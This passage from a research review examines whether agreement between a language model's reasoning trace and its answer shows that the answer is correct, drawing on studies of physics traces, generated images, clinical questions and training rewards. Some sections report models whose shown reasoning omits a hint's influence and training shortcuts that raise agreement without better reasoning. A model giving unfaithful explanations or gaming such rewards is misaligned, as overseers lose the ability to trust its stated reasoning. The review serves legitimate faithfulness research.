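They tested these methods on programming problems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their system was 16% more likely to select a correct program than systems that relied on generated tests, generated specifications or reworded problems. When it could also abstain, its reliability was 7% higher than that of the strongest alternative, which accepted a program only if at least half of the samples behaved the same way.

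The system could also select correct answers that a vote would reject. On one problem, only 7% of GPT-4o's programs were correct, while 23% shared the most common error. The system discarded a program with that error and selected a correct one. Rewording the problem did not produce a correct selection, which Dai and colleagues attribute to models repeating their mistakes when only the wording changes.

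## Can a stated scene or generated image be checked against the answer?

When a question comes with a picture, a model can go wrong before it does any reasoning, by misreading what the picture shows. To make such mistakes visible, Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, had models write down the scene. For each physics problem, the model fills in a form with four main parts:

- the initial state: the objects in the picture, with their positions, forces and quantities
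- the change: the physical rule that applies, and its effect
- the resulting state
- the final answer

The first three parts are an intermediate representation. Nothing runs them the way a computer runs a program, so a model can describe a scene that implies one answer and then give a different one.

Suppose the picture shows a block on a frictionless slope of 30°, and the question asks for its acceleration. Option A is 4.9 m/s² and option B is 8.5 m/s². The right answer is A, because g sin 30° = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9. Here are four ways a model might fill in the form:

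| Stated angle | Stated change | Resulting acceleration | Answer | Does the answer follow? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | g sin 30° | 4.9 | A | Yes | Yes |
| 30° | g sin 30° | 4.9 | B | No | No |
| 60° | g sin 60° | 8.5 | B | Yes | No |
| 60° | g cos 60° | 4.9 | A | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the trace leads to A but the model picks B. We can see this mismatch without knowing the true angle or the right option. In the third row, the model misreads the angle and everything else follows from the misreading, so the trace and answer agree. In the last row, the model misreads the angle and uses the wrong formula, and the two mistakes cancel.

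### Checks with and without reference data

Bourigault's verifier combines fixed rules with the judgements of another model, Claude Sonnet 4. It checks whether the stated scene is true using reference data about the picture, such as the real angle of the slope. Checking whether the stated change is possible requires only general physics, such as the fact that a net force to the right can't accelerate an object to the left. This second check could work as an error signal on new problems, but it doesn't involve the final answer.

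Only the check on whether the answer follows from the stated scene measures trace-answer agreement. The fixed rule for this check flags a numerical mismatch only when the two numbers differ by more than a factor of 100. It would miss the difference between 4.9 and 8.5, so the judge model has to catch most mismatches. The judge can also receive the correct answer, which nobody would have in real use.

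Two people with a background in introductory physics labelled 400 traces, and Bourigault compared the verifier's labels with theirs:

| Error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state is wrong | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Change is invalid | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Answer doesn't follow from the trace | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Unit or scale is wrong | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verifier is best at detecting mismatches between the trace and the answer, perhaps because this requires comparing two pieces of text rather than interpreting a picture.

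### How often a wrong scene matches its answer

Bourigault tested seven models that accept images. The last column of the table is a minimum calculated from the others, as explained below.

| Model | Right answers | Valid changes | Answers that follow from the trace | Right answers with an invalid trace | Traces without a valid change that still match (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 68% | 91% | 18% | 72% |
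| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 61% | 88% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 49% | 83% | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 47% | 82% | 33% | 66% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 44% | 80% | 34% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 38% | 78% | 35% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 30% | 72% | 42% | 60% |

Between 18% and 42% of right answers came with a trace that failed at least one check. Scoring only the answers would count these as successes. The paper reports a margin of error of at most 2.5 points, but each model answered only 194 to 244 problems per condition, which implies a margin of about six points for most of these figures.

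The share of invalid traces also depends on how strict the verifier is. In one setting, where it rejected any trace that failed either the rules or the judge model's check, it accepted only 36% of the four commercial models' traces on synthetic diagrams, although 79% of their answers were right. So at least 54% of those right answers had an invalid trace, compared with 18% to 35% for the same models in the table.

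Bourigault doesn't report how many invalid traces matched their answers, but we can calculate a minimum. For Claude Opus 4.7, 32% of traces lacked a valid change, and 9% had an answer that didn't follow from the trace. Even if all of the 9% were among the 32%, the other 23% lacked a valid change and still matched their answers, which is 72% of the traces without a valid change. In 6.5% of the audited cases for this check, the verifier abstained instead of finding an error. If we leave out that share of each model's traces, the minimum is still above half for all seven models.

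The minimum is lower for right answers alone. About 13.7% of Opus 4.7's responses combined a right answer with an invalid trace, and at least a third of those responses must have matched. For the three weakest models in the table, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so the published figures don't show whether any of these responses matched.

The error and mismatch rates also limit how useful a mismatch could be as an error signal. Opus 4.7 got 24% of the problems wrong and had mismatches in 9% of its responses. If every mismatch came with a wrong answer, the signal would flag 38% of Opus 4.7's errors and 48% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. In this best case, the AUROC of agreement would be between 0.69 and 0.74 for all seven models, and any mismatch on a right answer would lower it. Althoubi's AUROCs for vote share with Qwen3 were all above 0.8, but those problems were in text, so the comparison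 is only suggestive.

Agreement is likely high in part because models use the scene they state. When Bourigault edited one variable in a correct trace, for instance by reversing a force, the commercial models changed their answers in 84% of cases on average. A model that works from its own description will usually reach an answer that fits the description, even if it has misread the picture.

### Selecting and training for better traces

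The verifier can also choose among several traces. Bourigault sampled eight traces per problem and kept the one with the highest score, with agreement worth two of the seven points. This raised the share of valid traces by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Bourigault also used preference training, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned from pairs of a valid trace and a copy with one deliberate error. The table compares the methods on that model.

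| Method | Right answers | Answers that follow from the trace | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 42% | 72% | 42% |
| Best of eight by fixed rules | 43% | 78% | 34% |
| Best of eight by rules and judge model | 44% | 80% | 30% |
| Preference training | 44% | 81% | 25% |

Both methods improved the traces much more than the answers. Preference training cut the share of right answers with invalid traces by about two fifths but raised accuracy by only two points. The trained model was better at recognising the kinds of deliberate error it had seen in training (84%) than real errors by the untrained model (71%).

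Preference training probably makes agreement less useful for finding errors. Mismatches could have flagged at most 48% of the wrong answers before training and at most 34% afterwards. The maximum fell because mismatches became rarer while wrong answers stayed nearly as common.

A vote over the same eight samples might have raised accuracy by as much as the verifier did. Bourigault describes a version that adds ten points to every trace with the most common answer, but gives no results for it. That bonus would nearly always be enough to make the most common answer win.

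### Asking for a trace changes the answer

Filling in the form strongly affects a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 73.2% of the time with the form and 31.4% when it had to give only an answer. Its answer changed in 84% of cases.

Some of the changes made answers worse. Only 16% of answers stayed the same, so at most 16% of problems had the same right answer both times. Unless some of the recorded changes were only differences in wording, at least 15% of problems went from right to wrong and at least 57% went from wrong to right.

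The form is worth using with Opus 4.7 for its accuracy alone. But the 91% agreement rate applies to answers the model gives with the form, so we can't use that rate to judge answers it gives without the form. Checking a direct answer would require comparing it with the answer from the form, as Madhwal and colleagues did with sub-questions, and the two would differ 84% of the time. Self-consistency avoids this problem because every sample uses the same prompt as the answer being checked.

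### Scoring a generated image

Some models can draw as well as read images, so their intermediate representation can be a picture. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, tested such models on 3,000 problems. In geometry, for example, the model first draws extra lines on the diagram and then answers using both the original and the new version. GPT-4o gives each response two scores from 1 to 5:

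- Image fidelity measures whether the new image follows the instruction to draw it, and whether it is clear and relevant.
- Answer-image alignment measures whether the answer is consistent with the new image and with the question.

Alignment is the closer of the two to trace-answer agreement, but it also covers whether the answer suits the question and whether the reasoning is coherent. GPT-4o is also given the original image, so if it can solve the problem, it may give a low score to a wrong answer that matches the generated image.

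The two scores can differ widely, and neither is a reliable guide to accuracy:

| System and type of problem | Image fidelity | Answer-image alignment | Accuracy with a new image | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUME+, charts | 1.01 | 4.41 | 58% | 80% |
| GPT-4o with GPT-image, geometry | 4.69 | 4.72 | 27% | 27% |
| Bagel, geometry | 3.05 | 4.52 | 30% | 29% |
| Bagel, puzzles and games | 2.66 | 2.86 | 32% | 24% |

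The images ILLUME+ drew for charts were almost useless, yet its answers scored 4.41 for alignment, probably because GPT-4o gave high scores to answers that fitted the original chart. In geometry, GPT-4o with GPT-image had nearly perfect scores for both fidelity and alignment, but 73% of its answers were wrong.

Wen and colleagues conclude that high alignment is necessary but not sufficient for generated images to help. Bagel's results seem to conflict with the first part of that claim, because generating images helped it most on puzzles and games, the category where its alignment was lowest.

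Alignment is somewhat related to accuracy across systems. Among the 15 systems with published scores, the rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.56 for average alignment and about 0.46 for image fidelity. On charts alone, the correlation for alignment is only about 0.2. Wen and colleagues don't report whether right answers have higher alignment than wrong ones from the same system, so we can't calculate an AUROC for alignment as an error signal.

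Drawing an image also usually makes the answer less accurate. Of the seven models in the main results that answered both with and without a new image, six were less accurate overall with the image. Ovis-U1's accuracy fell from 32% to 24%.

### Do models use their intermediate images?

An answer can match a generated image even if the model ignored that image and worked from the original picture. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by corrupting the generated images. It used 1,200 problems that a model usually couldn't solve from a written description of the picture. The model being tested proposes an edit, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line, and a separate image editor makes the edit and returns the new image. In the corrupted version, the editor alters something that matters for the answer, and the researchers don't tell the model.

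| Model | Accuracy, normal edits | Accuracy, corrupted edits | 3D scenes, normal edits | 3D scenes, corrupted edits | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 39.3% | 67.5% | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.2% | 53.9% | 77.5% | 64.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.7% | 34.8% | 57.0% | 40.0% | 54.2% |

Models clearly used the images in 3D scenes, where corrupting them lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points. In one case, o3 counted two objects with the normal edit and five with the corrupted one. Elsewhere, corruption had little or no effect on accuracy. The last column probably overstates how much the models depended on the images, because Yan and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with normal edits to see how often answers change by chance.

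Some of the corrupted images were also poor tests. In an audit of 120, only 57% met all five quality criteria, including whether the editor had changed something relevant and whether the result looked plausible. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points on the cases that met all five, although there were only 68.

Using an image doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 was right 50.2% of the time when it reasoned in text alone, compared with 44.6% with normal edits. Relying on the image can also make it less useful for checking the answer, because a model that trusts a misleading image will tend to give an answer with the same error.

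Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score one key step in each response with normal edits. One score, from 0 to 1, measured whether the later reasoning used what the edited image showed, and another measured whether the editor had done what the model requested. The averages below combine their results for the three kinds of problem.

| Model | Used the image, right answers | Used the image, wrong answers | Edit was faithful, right answers | Edit was faithful, wrong answers |
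|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Neither score separates right answers from wrong ones well. GPT-5.4 had access to the correct answer while scoring, which might have biased its scores toward right responses, so the true differences could be smaller.

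*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) reports larger differences on 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems. Its score, out of 100, measures how closely a model's written and drawn steps follow an expert's solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 81.4 when its answer was right and 64.7 when it was wrong. For GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image, the averages were 78.4 and 68.8. Some weaker models had too few right answers for a useful comparison; Janus-Pro, for example, answered one of 269 problems correctly.

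Computing this score requires an expert solution for every problem, so it can't serve as an error signal on new ones, and it doesn't measure whether a trace agrees with its own answer. The results do suggest that the drawings may be less informative than the text about whether the answer is right. For GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image, the drawings covered 95.7% of the visual evidence in the expert solution when the answer was right and 87.7% when it was wrong. The text covered 87.2% of the key written points when the answer was right and 68.8% when it was wrong.

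### The missing comparison with self-consistency

None of these four studies includes a self-consistency baseline in its main results, so they don't show whether comparing an answer with a stated scene or a generated image finds errors better than voting does, or finds errors that voting would miss.

Either method could do better. A vote can correct an occasional misreading of the slope that an agreement check misses, as with the bad expansion of 3(x − 2). Agreement works better when a model describes the scene correctly but picks option B in most samples, for example because it is biased toward that position in the list.

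Researchers might be able to test this without running any models, because Bourigault released about 48,000 model outputs with the verifier's labels, including sets of up to 16 traces for the same problem. They could calculate both vote share and trace-answer agreement for the same responses.

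## When does agreement show that the reasoning is valid?

A trace and an answer can agree for at least four reasons. The derivation may be valid, the match may be due to chance, the model may have chosen the answer first and justified it afterwards, or an error may have affected both the trace and the answer. The table illustrates each reason with the equation 3(x − 2) = 24 and gives an observation that would help to identify it.

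| Source of agreement | Example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | The trace divides by 3, adds 2 and reaches 10 | Every step passes a check that doesn't use the final answer, and changing a necessary step changes the answer |
| Chance | In a multiple-choice version, a slip takes the trace to option C and the model also guesses C | The match disappears when the model tries again |
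| Answer chosen first | The model settles on 10 at once and writes the algebra afterwards | The answer stays the same when researchers cut or corrupt the steps |
| Shared error | The trace expands the bracket as 3x − 2 and the model returns 26/3 | Changing the trace changes the answer, but a solver that expands the bracket correctly disagrees |

These sources can overlap, since a model can choose 10 first and still write valid algebra. Tests that only edit the trace can't distinguish a valid derivation from a shared error, because the answer depends on the trace in both cases. Distinguishing them requires checking the steps or comparing the answer with one from another source, though even a separate program sometimes repeats the trace's mistake. A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid either, since some correct answers came with invalid physical traces.

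### Matches by chance

If two wrong answers are independent, the probability that they match depends on how wrong answers are distributed. With q_i for the probability that a wrong answer is option i, it is

$$C=\sum_i q_i^2$$

If the three wrong options on a four-option question are equally likely, C = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. An AIME problem has 999 possible wrong answers, so C would be about 0.001 if they were equally likely.

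C rises when many of the wrong answers are the same. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, C = 0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.535. If 40% of the wrong answers to an AIME problem are the same number, C is at least 0.16, or 160 times the figure for an even spread. Althoubi's collision index estimates C from samples, so the concentrated errors found with reasoning switched on also mean that wrong answers match more often.

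Suppose two independent answers each have a probability a of being right. The probability that a matching pair is right is then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})=\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2C}$$

| Kind of question | C | Right if they match, a = 60% | Right if they match, a = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, even spread | 0.333 | 87% | 57% |
| Four options, one common error | 0.535 | 81% | 45% |
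| AIME, even spread | 0.001 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| AIME, one common error | 0.16 | 93% | 74% |

The same match can therefore be near-proof on an open numerical question and weaker than a coin toss on a multiple-choice one.

The formula suits answers from separate responses, such as a direct answer and one reached through sub-questions. A trace and its own answer are rarely independent, because the model generates the answer conditioned on the trace. They agree by chance mainly when the answer is a guess that doesn't depend on the trace, or when two mistakes in the trace cancel out. Removing the answer options would be a useful test, since it should eliminate most chance matches but not agreement caused by misreading the question.

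### Answers chosen before the reasoning

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises two 2023 studies that introduced the main ways of testing whether a trace is faithful. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a hint at an answer, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, made models answer early, and found that the reasoning often had no effect on the answer. Comparing a trace with its answer would reveal neither problem, because a trace that leaves out the hint can still lead to the hinted answer.

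Later studies extended both designs. In 2025, Matton and colleagues used a second model to write realistic variants of a question with one concept changed, and measured the effect on the answer. In 2026, Yüksel and colleagues repeated the hint test on twelve reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint's influence 87.5% of the time in their internal reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in the text they showed to users. A faithfulness test's result can therefore depend on which text researchers read.

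Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the truncation test into a score. They cut a trace of T tokens after each token and record p_k, the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average distance between p_k and the final value p_T:

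$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\left(p_k,\,p_T\right)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability of the answer is 0.9 before the first step and stays there, the score is 0. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle-like tasks, and the score was below 0.1 on 18 of them. They conclude that the answer was in effect fixed before the model started to reason. A low score doesn't mean that the steps are wrong, and an easy question can also produce one.

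Jeripity Venkata instead looked at cases where the answer changed. Eight model configurations answered questions about 200 facts after being given a document that contradicted the correct answer. For obscure facts, one prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers under the two prompts.

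The reasoning behind the opposite answers was almost the same. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the traces using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Average similarity was 0.784 when the answers were opposite, which is 96% of the 0.817 average when they matched. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. In both traces, the model described a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one, it then suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician and accepted the document's claim, while in the other it rejected the claim.

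Each of those traces fits its own answer, although at most one of the answers is right. If a trace could support either answer with only its last sentence changed, it provides little evidence for the one the model chose.

The 96% probably overstates how little the reasoning changed. Embeddings largely reflect a text's topic, so two texts about the same person will be similar whatever they conclude. The phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed are also the ones most likely to explain why the model favored one source over the other. Jeripity Venkata found one clear exception: GPT-4o's reasoning was 0.132 less similar when its answers were opposite. One trace contained specific facts and the other an admission of ignorance. This result rests on 12 cases. The other configurations had 3 to 13 cases each, too few to rule out smaller effects.

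### Consistent answers to clinical questions

A doctor may rely on a model's reasons as well as its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested such reasons with 150 questions from a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. Six models answered each question and listed the clinical concepts behind their answer, usually five. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of listed concepts whose deletion changed the answer.

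One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding. Its answer changed when the researchers deleted the heart defect but not when they deleted the facial features. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 0.6. The average score over all models and questions was 0.23.

Bolla and colleagues also drew ten samples per question and measured the share that gave the same answer. This share had a rank correlation of −0.47 with the faithfulness score, so when a model's answer was more consistent, fewer of its stated reasons tended to affect it. Right answers had lower faithfulness scores than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40). The researchers take this as a warning that a consistent model may be using a stable shortcut instead of stable reasoning.

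The first of two other explanations for the correlation is random variation. An answer that a model gives 60% of the time will change in about 40% of cases when the model is asked again, while one it gives 95% of the time will change in about 5%. Inconsistent answers would therefore score higher even if the deletions had no effect. Bolla and colleagues describe no control in which they repeated the question with nothing deleted. If they re-asked with the same randomness as in the ten samples, random variation could account for a good part of the −0.47.

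The second is redundancy. An easy case may contain several clues pointing to the same diagnosis, so deleting any one of them changes nothing even if the model used them all. Consistent with this, scores rose with difficulty (rank correlation 0.41). It's also unclear what some of the deletions removed. Two of the three concepts that counted as causal in the newborn's case were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, which are diagnoses the model inferred, not findings in the case description.

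The low scores show that the listed concepts poorly predict what would change a model's answer, but not that consistent answers come from worse reasoning than inconsistent ones.

Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with each other. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of five that share one concept overlap by 1/9, or 11%. The 8.8% is weak evidence that the models reasoned differently, because when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average. The measure apparently gives low values for any two lists, perhaps because models word the same concept differently.

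### Traces in different languages

If a mismatch always came from bad reasoning, it would mean the same thing in every language. The next table shows data from Ovalle and colleagues for checking this in Llama-4-Scout. Their judge model chose the option that each trace supported. The figures for right answers are calculated from the others.

| Language | Unsupported, all answers | Unsupported, right answers | Unsupported, wrong answers | Wrong divided by right |
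|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.6% | 1.4% | 10.9% | 8 |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 1.6% | 17.1% | 11 |
| Ukrainian | 3.7% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8 |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 2.0% | 21.5% | 11 |
| Hindi | 6.9% | 2.2% | 27.0% | 12 |
| Korean | 12.6% | 8.9% | 27.6% | 3 |

Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that traces in non-Latin scripts fail to support their answers at least twice as often as traces in Latin scripts. For this model, however, Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, does slightly better than Spanish. Unsupported answers are more common in Arabic and Hindi than in English, but they are at least as strong a sign of error. They are a weaker sign in Korean, because many correct answers also lack support.

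Some of the Korean mismatches may come from translation, since a mistranslated step can make a sound trace look unsupported. Ovalle and colleagues had another model translate all the non-English traces into English before judging them, and checked only a small sample of the translations by hand.

Of the faults the judge model found in the traces, 24% were ambiguous facts, 23% were unsupported claims and 18% were illogical leaps. A trace can contain any of these and still point clearly to the model's answer, so the trace and answer can agree even though the reasoning isn't valid.

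### Does a detector use the reasoning at all?

Some error detectors take whole traces as input, but this doesn't mean that their scores depend on the reasoning. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, devised two controls that leave the reasoning intact and change only the answer:

- FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one.
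- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce an answer.

In both controls, a response that was originally wrong still counts as wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should keep working. Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the controls to seven existing detectors with five models and four benchmarks, using ten samples per question.

Detectors that compare only the final answers fall to an AUROC of 0.50 under FORCE because all the answers are the same. RACE is a detector that combines the consistency of reasoning across samples with the agreement between reasoning and answer. With Gemma-3-27B on a task that involves tracking swapped objects, its AUROC was 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE. With the same model on GPQA Diamond, its AUROC was 0.24 under FORCE, far worse than chance, and 0.59 under REMOVE.

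Both controls affect a detector that compares the trace with the answer. When a response reaches 26/3 through the bad expansion and returns 26/3, FORCE changes the answer to 10, creating a mismatch that should make the error easier to find. REMOVE takes away one of the two things the detector compares. The detector should therefore give different results under the two controls even if it reads every step. This can't explain the 0.24, however, because the new mismatches should have raised the AUROC.

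Passing the controls doesn't show that a detector checks the logic either, as Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge. Their own detector, TRACT, gives nearly the same results under both controls, mainly because it discards the answer announcements before scoring. It uses features such as the number of question marks and hedging words, the length of steps, and how much vocabulary the ten samples share. Its AUROC under FORCE ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. On MATH-500, the features for shared vocabulary and repeated names alone reached an AUROC of 0.80, so part of TRACT's success comes from agreement across samples, measured on words instead of answers.

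TRACT seems to add something to the existing detectors. For GPT-OSS-120B, TRACT's average AUROC over the four benchmarks was 0.72 alone and 0.84 when combined with the best existing detector.

### When prediction is enough

TRACT illustrates a common reply to worries about faithfulness, that an error signal only has to predict errors. Hedging words can be more common in traces that lead to wrong answers, even though they don't make the answers wrong.

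An unfaithful reasoning trace can still be useful for decisions that depend only on whether the answer is correct. A system can use the trace's agreement with the answer to decide whether to withhold the answer, send it to a person, or draw more samples, as long as the operator has measured this signal in a similar setting.

Agreement isn't enough for someone who relies on the reasoning itself, such as a doctor who wants to know which finding led to a diagnosis, a student learning a method, or an auditor looking for the influence of a hint. They can use an agreement check only to reject traces. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, proves that a model whose reasoning produces its actions must pass a set of consistency checks between the parts of its trace. However, a model can pass all of these checks and still compute its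 actions in some other way.

Agreement can also fail to predict correctness when conditions change. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, started models' reasoning about images with a false statement and let them continue. Many of the right answers then disagreed with their reasoning traces, and the models most robust to the false statements had the most mismatches. A model that ignores a false start and answers from the image will look inconsistent even though it avoided the error. Rejecting mismatched answers in this setting would discard many correct ones.

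### What training does to agreement

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers and ignoring the steps. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, tracked trace-answer agreement while they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way. Accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 51% to 54%, but the share of responses whose trace and answer disagreed also rose, from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Responses with a right answer and a conflicting trace rose from 2% to 6% of the total.

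Training on answers alone increased mismatches and made the traces less trustworthy as explanations, but it may have made disagreement slightly better at finding errors. At step 60, there were so few mismatches that they could have flagged at most about 13% of the errors. By the end of training, about 12% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones disagreed with their traces, which gives an AUROC of about 0.58.

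*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* also reports that agreement fell, from 85.2% to 81.3% on mathematical questions about images and from 82.3% to 79.7% on questions about videos. Human experts who judged 50 responses from each set found declines of only two or three responses. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of just 57.9% after training on answers to questions about everyday videos, but gives no figure from before training.

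The reward may not be the only cause. The training method in *GRPO-CARE* normally includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. When Chen, Ge and colleagues removed the penalty and still rewarded only the outcome, agreement was higher, at 70.0%, and so was accuracy. They suggest that the penalty restricts the reasoning more than the answer because the reasoning is much longer.

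Results for text are similarly mixed across the 40 puzzle-like tasks studied by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues. Training on correct answers lowered the causal importance of the reasoning on 19 tasks. A second score, which measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for another model to reach the same answer with and without seeing the question, fell on 17 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so using the steps would have earned it little extra reward.

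Rewarding agreement directly can restore it. The answer-consistent method shuffles the answer options and asks the model to answer again from the same reasoning trace. Shuffling prevents the model from agreeing with its first answer just by copying the letter that often ends a trace. The method gives the largest bonus when both answers are right. After supervised training on written-out reasoning, the model chose the same option again in only 5.9% of cases on one video benchmark, which is less than random guessing would give. Rewarding correct answers alone raised this to 10.4%, and adding the consistency bonus raised it to 17.3%. On another benchmark, the three figures were 31.4%, 49.8% and 74.6%. The bonus also raised average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on videos and 1.5 on mathematics, compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

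Agreement can also rise without the answers improving. One variant in *GRPO-CARE* used a reference model to regenerate the answer from the trace and gave a bonus if that answer was correct.

| Training, all without the penalty | Agreement | Accuracy, familiar settings | Accuracy, new kitchens | Accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 70.0% | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| Bonus for a correct regenerated answer | 86.4% | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
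| Bonus for above-average support | 82.4% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% |

The regeneration bonus produced the highest agreement but slightly lower accuracy than no bonus. A likely shortcut is to state the answer plainly at the end of the trace, which makes the answer easy to regenerate even if the steps are poor. The bonus in the last row goes only to right answers, and only when the trace makes the answer more probable than other traces for the same question do. Chen, Ge and colleagues limited it to right answers to avoid reinforcing consistent but wrong responses, like the one that reaches 26/3 in its trace and gives it as the answer.

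In *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded agreement between the trace and the answer without using correct answers in the main training. Two of the five parts of their reward measure how closely the trace resembles the answer in meaning and in wording. The others measure whether the trace avoids repetition, fits the image and moves coherently from step to step. A model could raise the first two by filling the trace with restatements of its answer, even if the answer is wrong.

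The full reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 74.8 to 81.4. Using only the parts of the reward for the image and for coherent steps raised it to 80.7, so the two agreement parts and the repetition penalty together added just 0.7. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reasoning in about 91% of roughly 100 comparisons. But the trained model also wrote longer traces, which a judge may prefer, and nobody checked by hand whether the steps were correct. The results don't show whether the reasoning became more valid or only more convincing.

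Combining rewards can cause further problems. Zhao and colleagues found that a reward for agreement made answers and reasoning match again, but that training could collapse into shortcuts when they also included examples with misleading text. Jia and colleagues had more success with a reward for the quality of the whole trace. They used another model to rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning, which cut correct answers with conflicting traces from about 6% of responses to 1%. But the ranking model had no access to the images, so it couldn't check whether a trace described them correctly.

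If training makes right and wrong answers agree with their traces equally often, agreement stops being an error signal. This is a reason not to use the same agreement check both as a reward and as a test of the trained model.

### A second model as a check on shared errors

None of these rewards removes an error that the trace and the answer share. A second model helped Tan and colleagues to detect errors that the first repeated on every sample, and Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a cheap way to use one. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer without generating anything. With p_v(t) for the probability it gives to token t of an answer with T tokens, cross-model perplexity is

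$$\text{CMP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(t)\right)$$

High perplexity suggests an error. For a two-token answer, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10 if the second model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and about 1.1 if it gives both a probability of 0.9.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model's accuracy was over 5 percentage points higher. It also includes two signals that take more compute.

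| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model gives the same answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Comparing the two models' answers worked better than drawing ten samples from one model on three of the four benchmarks. The large gap on GSM8K is less impressive because one of the second models, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 90% of the time, while two of the models it checked were right only 24% and 37% of the time. A system with access to Qwen2.5-7B could have returned its answers directly.

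The second model doesn't always need to be more accurate than the first. On MMLU, the accuracy gap between the two models had almost no relation to how well perplexity detected errors, and some of the best results came from pairs of similarly sized models from different families. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own uncertainty. On TriviaQA, larger gaps did help, probably because the second model has to know facts that the first doesn't.

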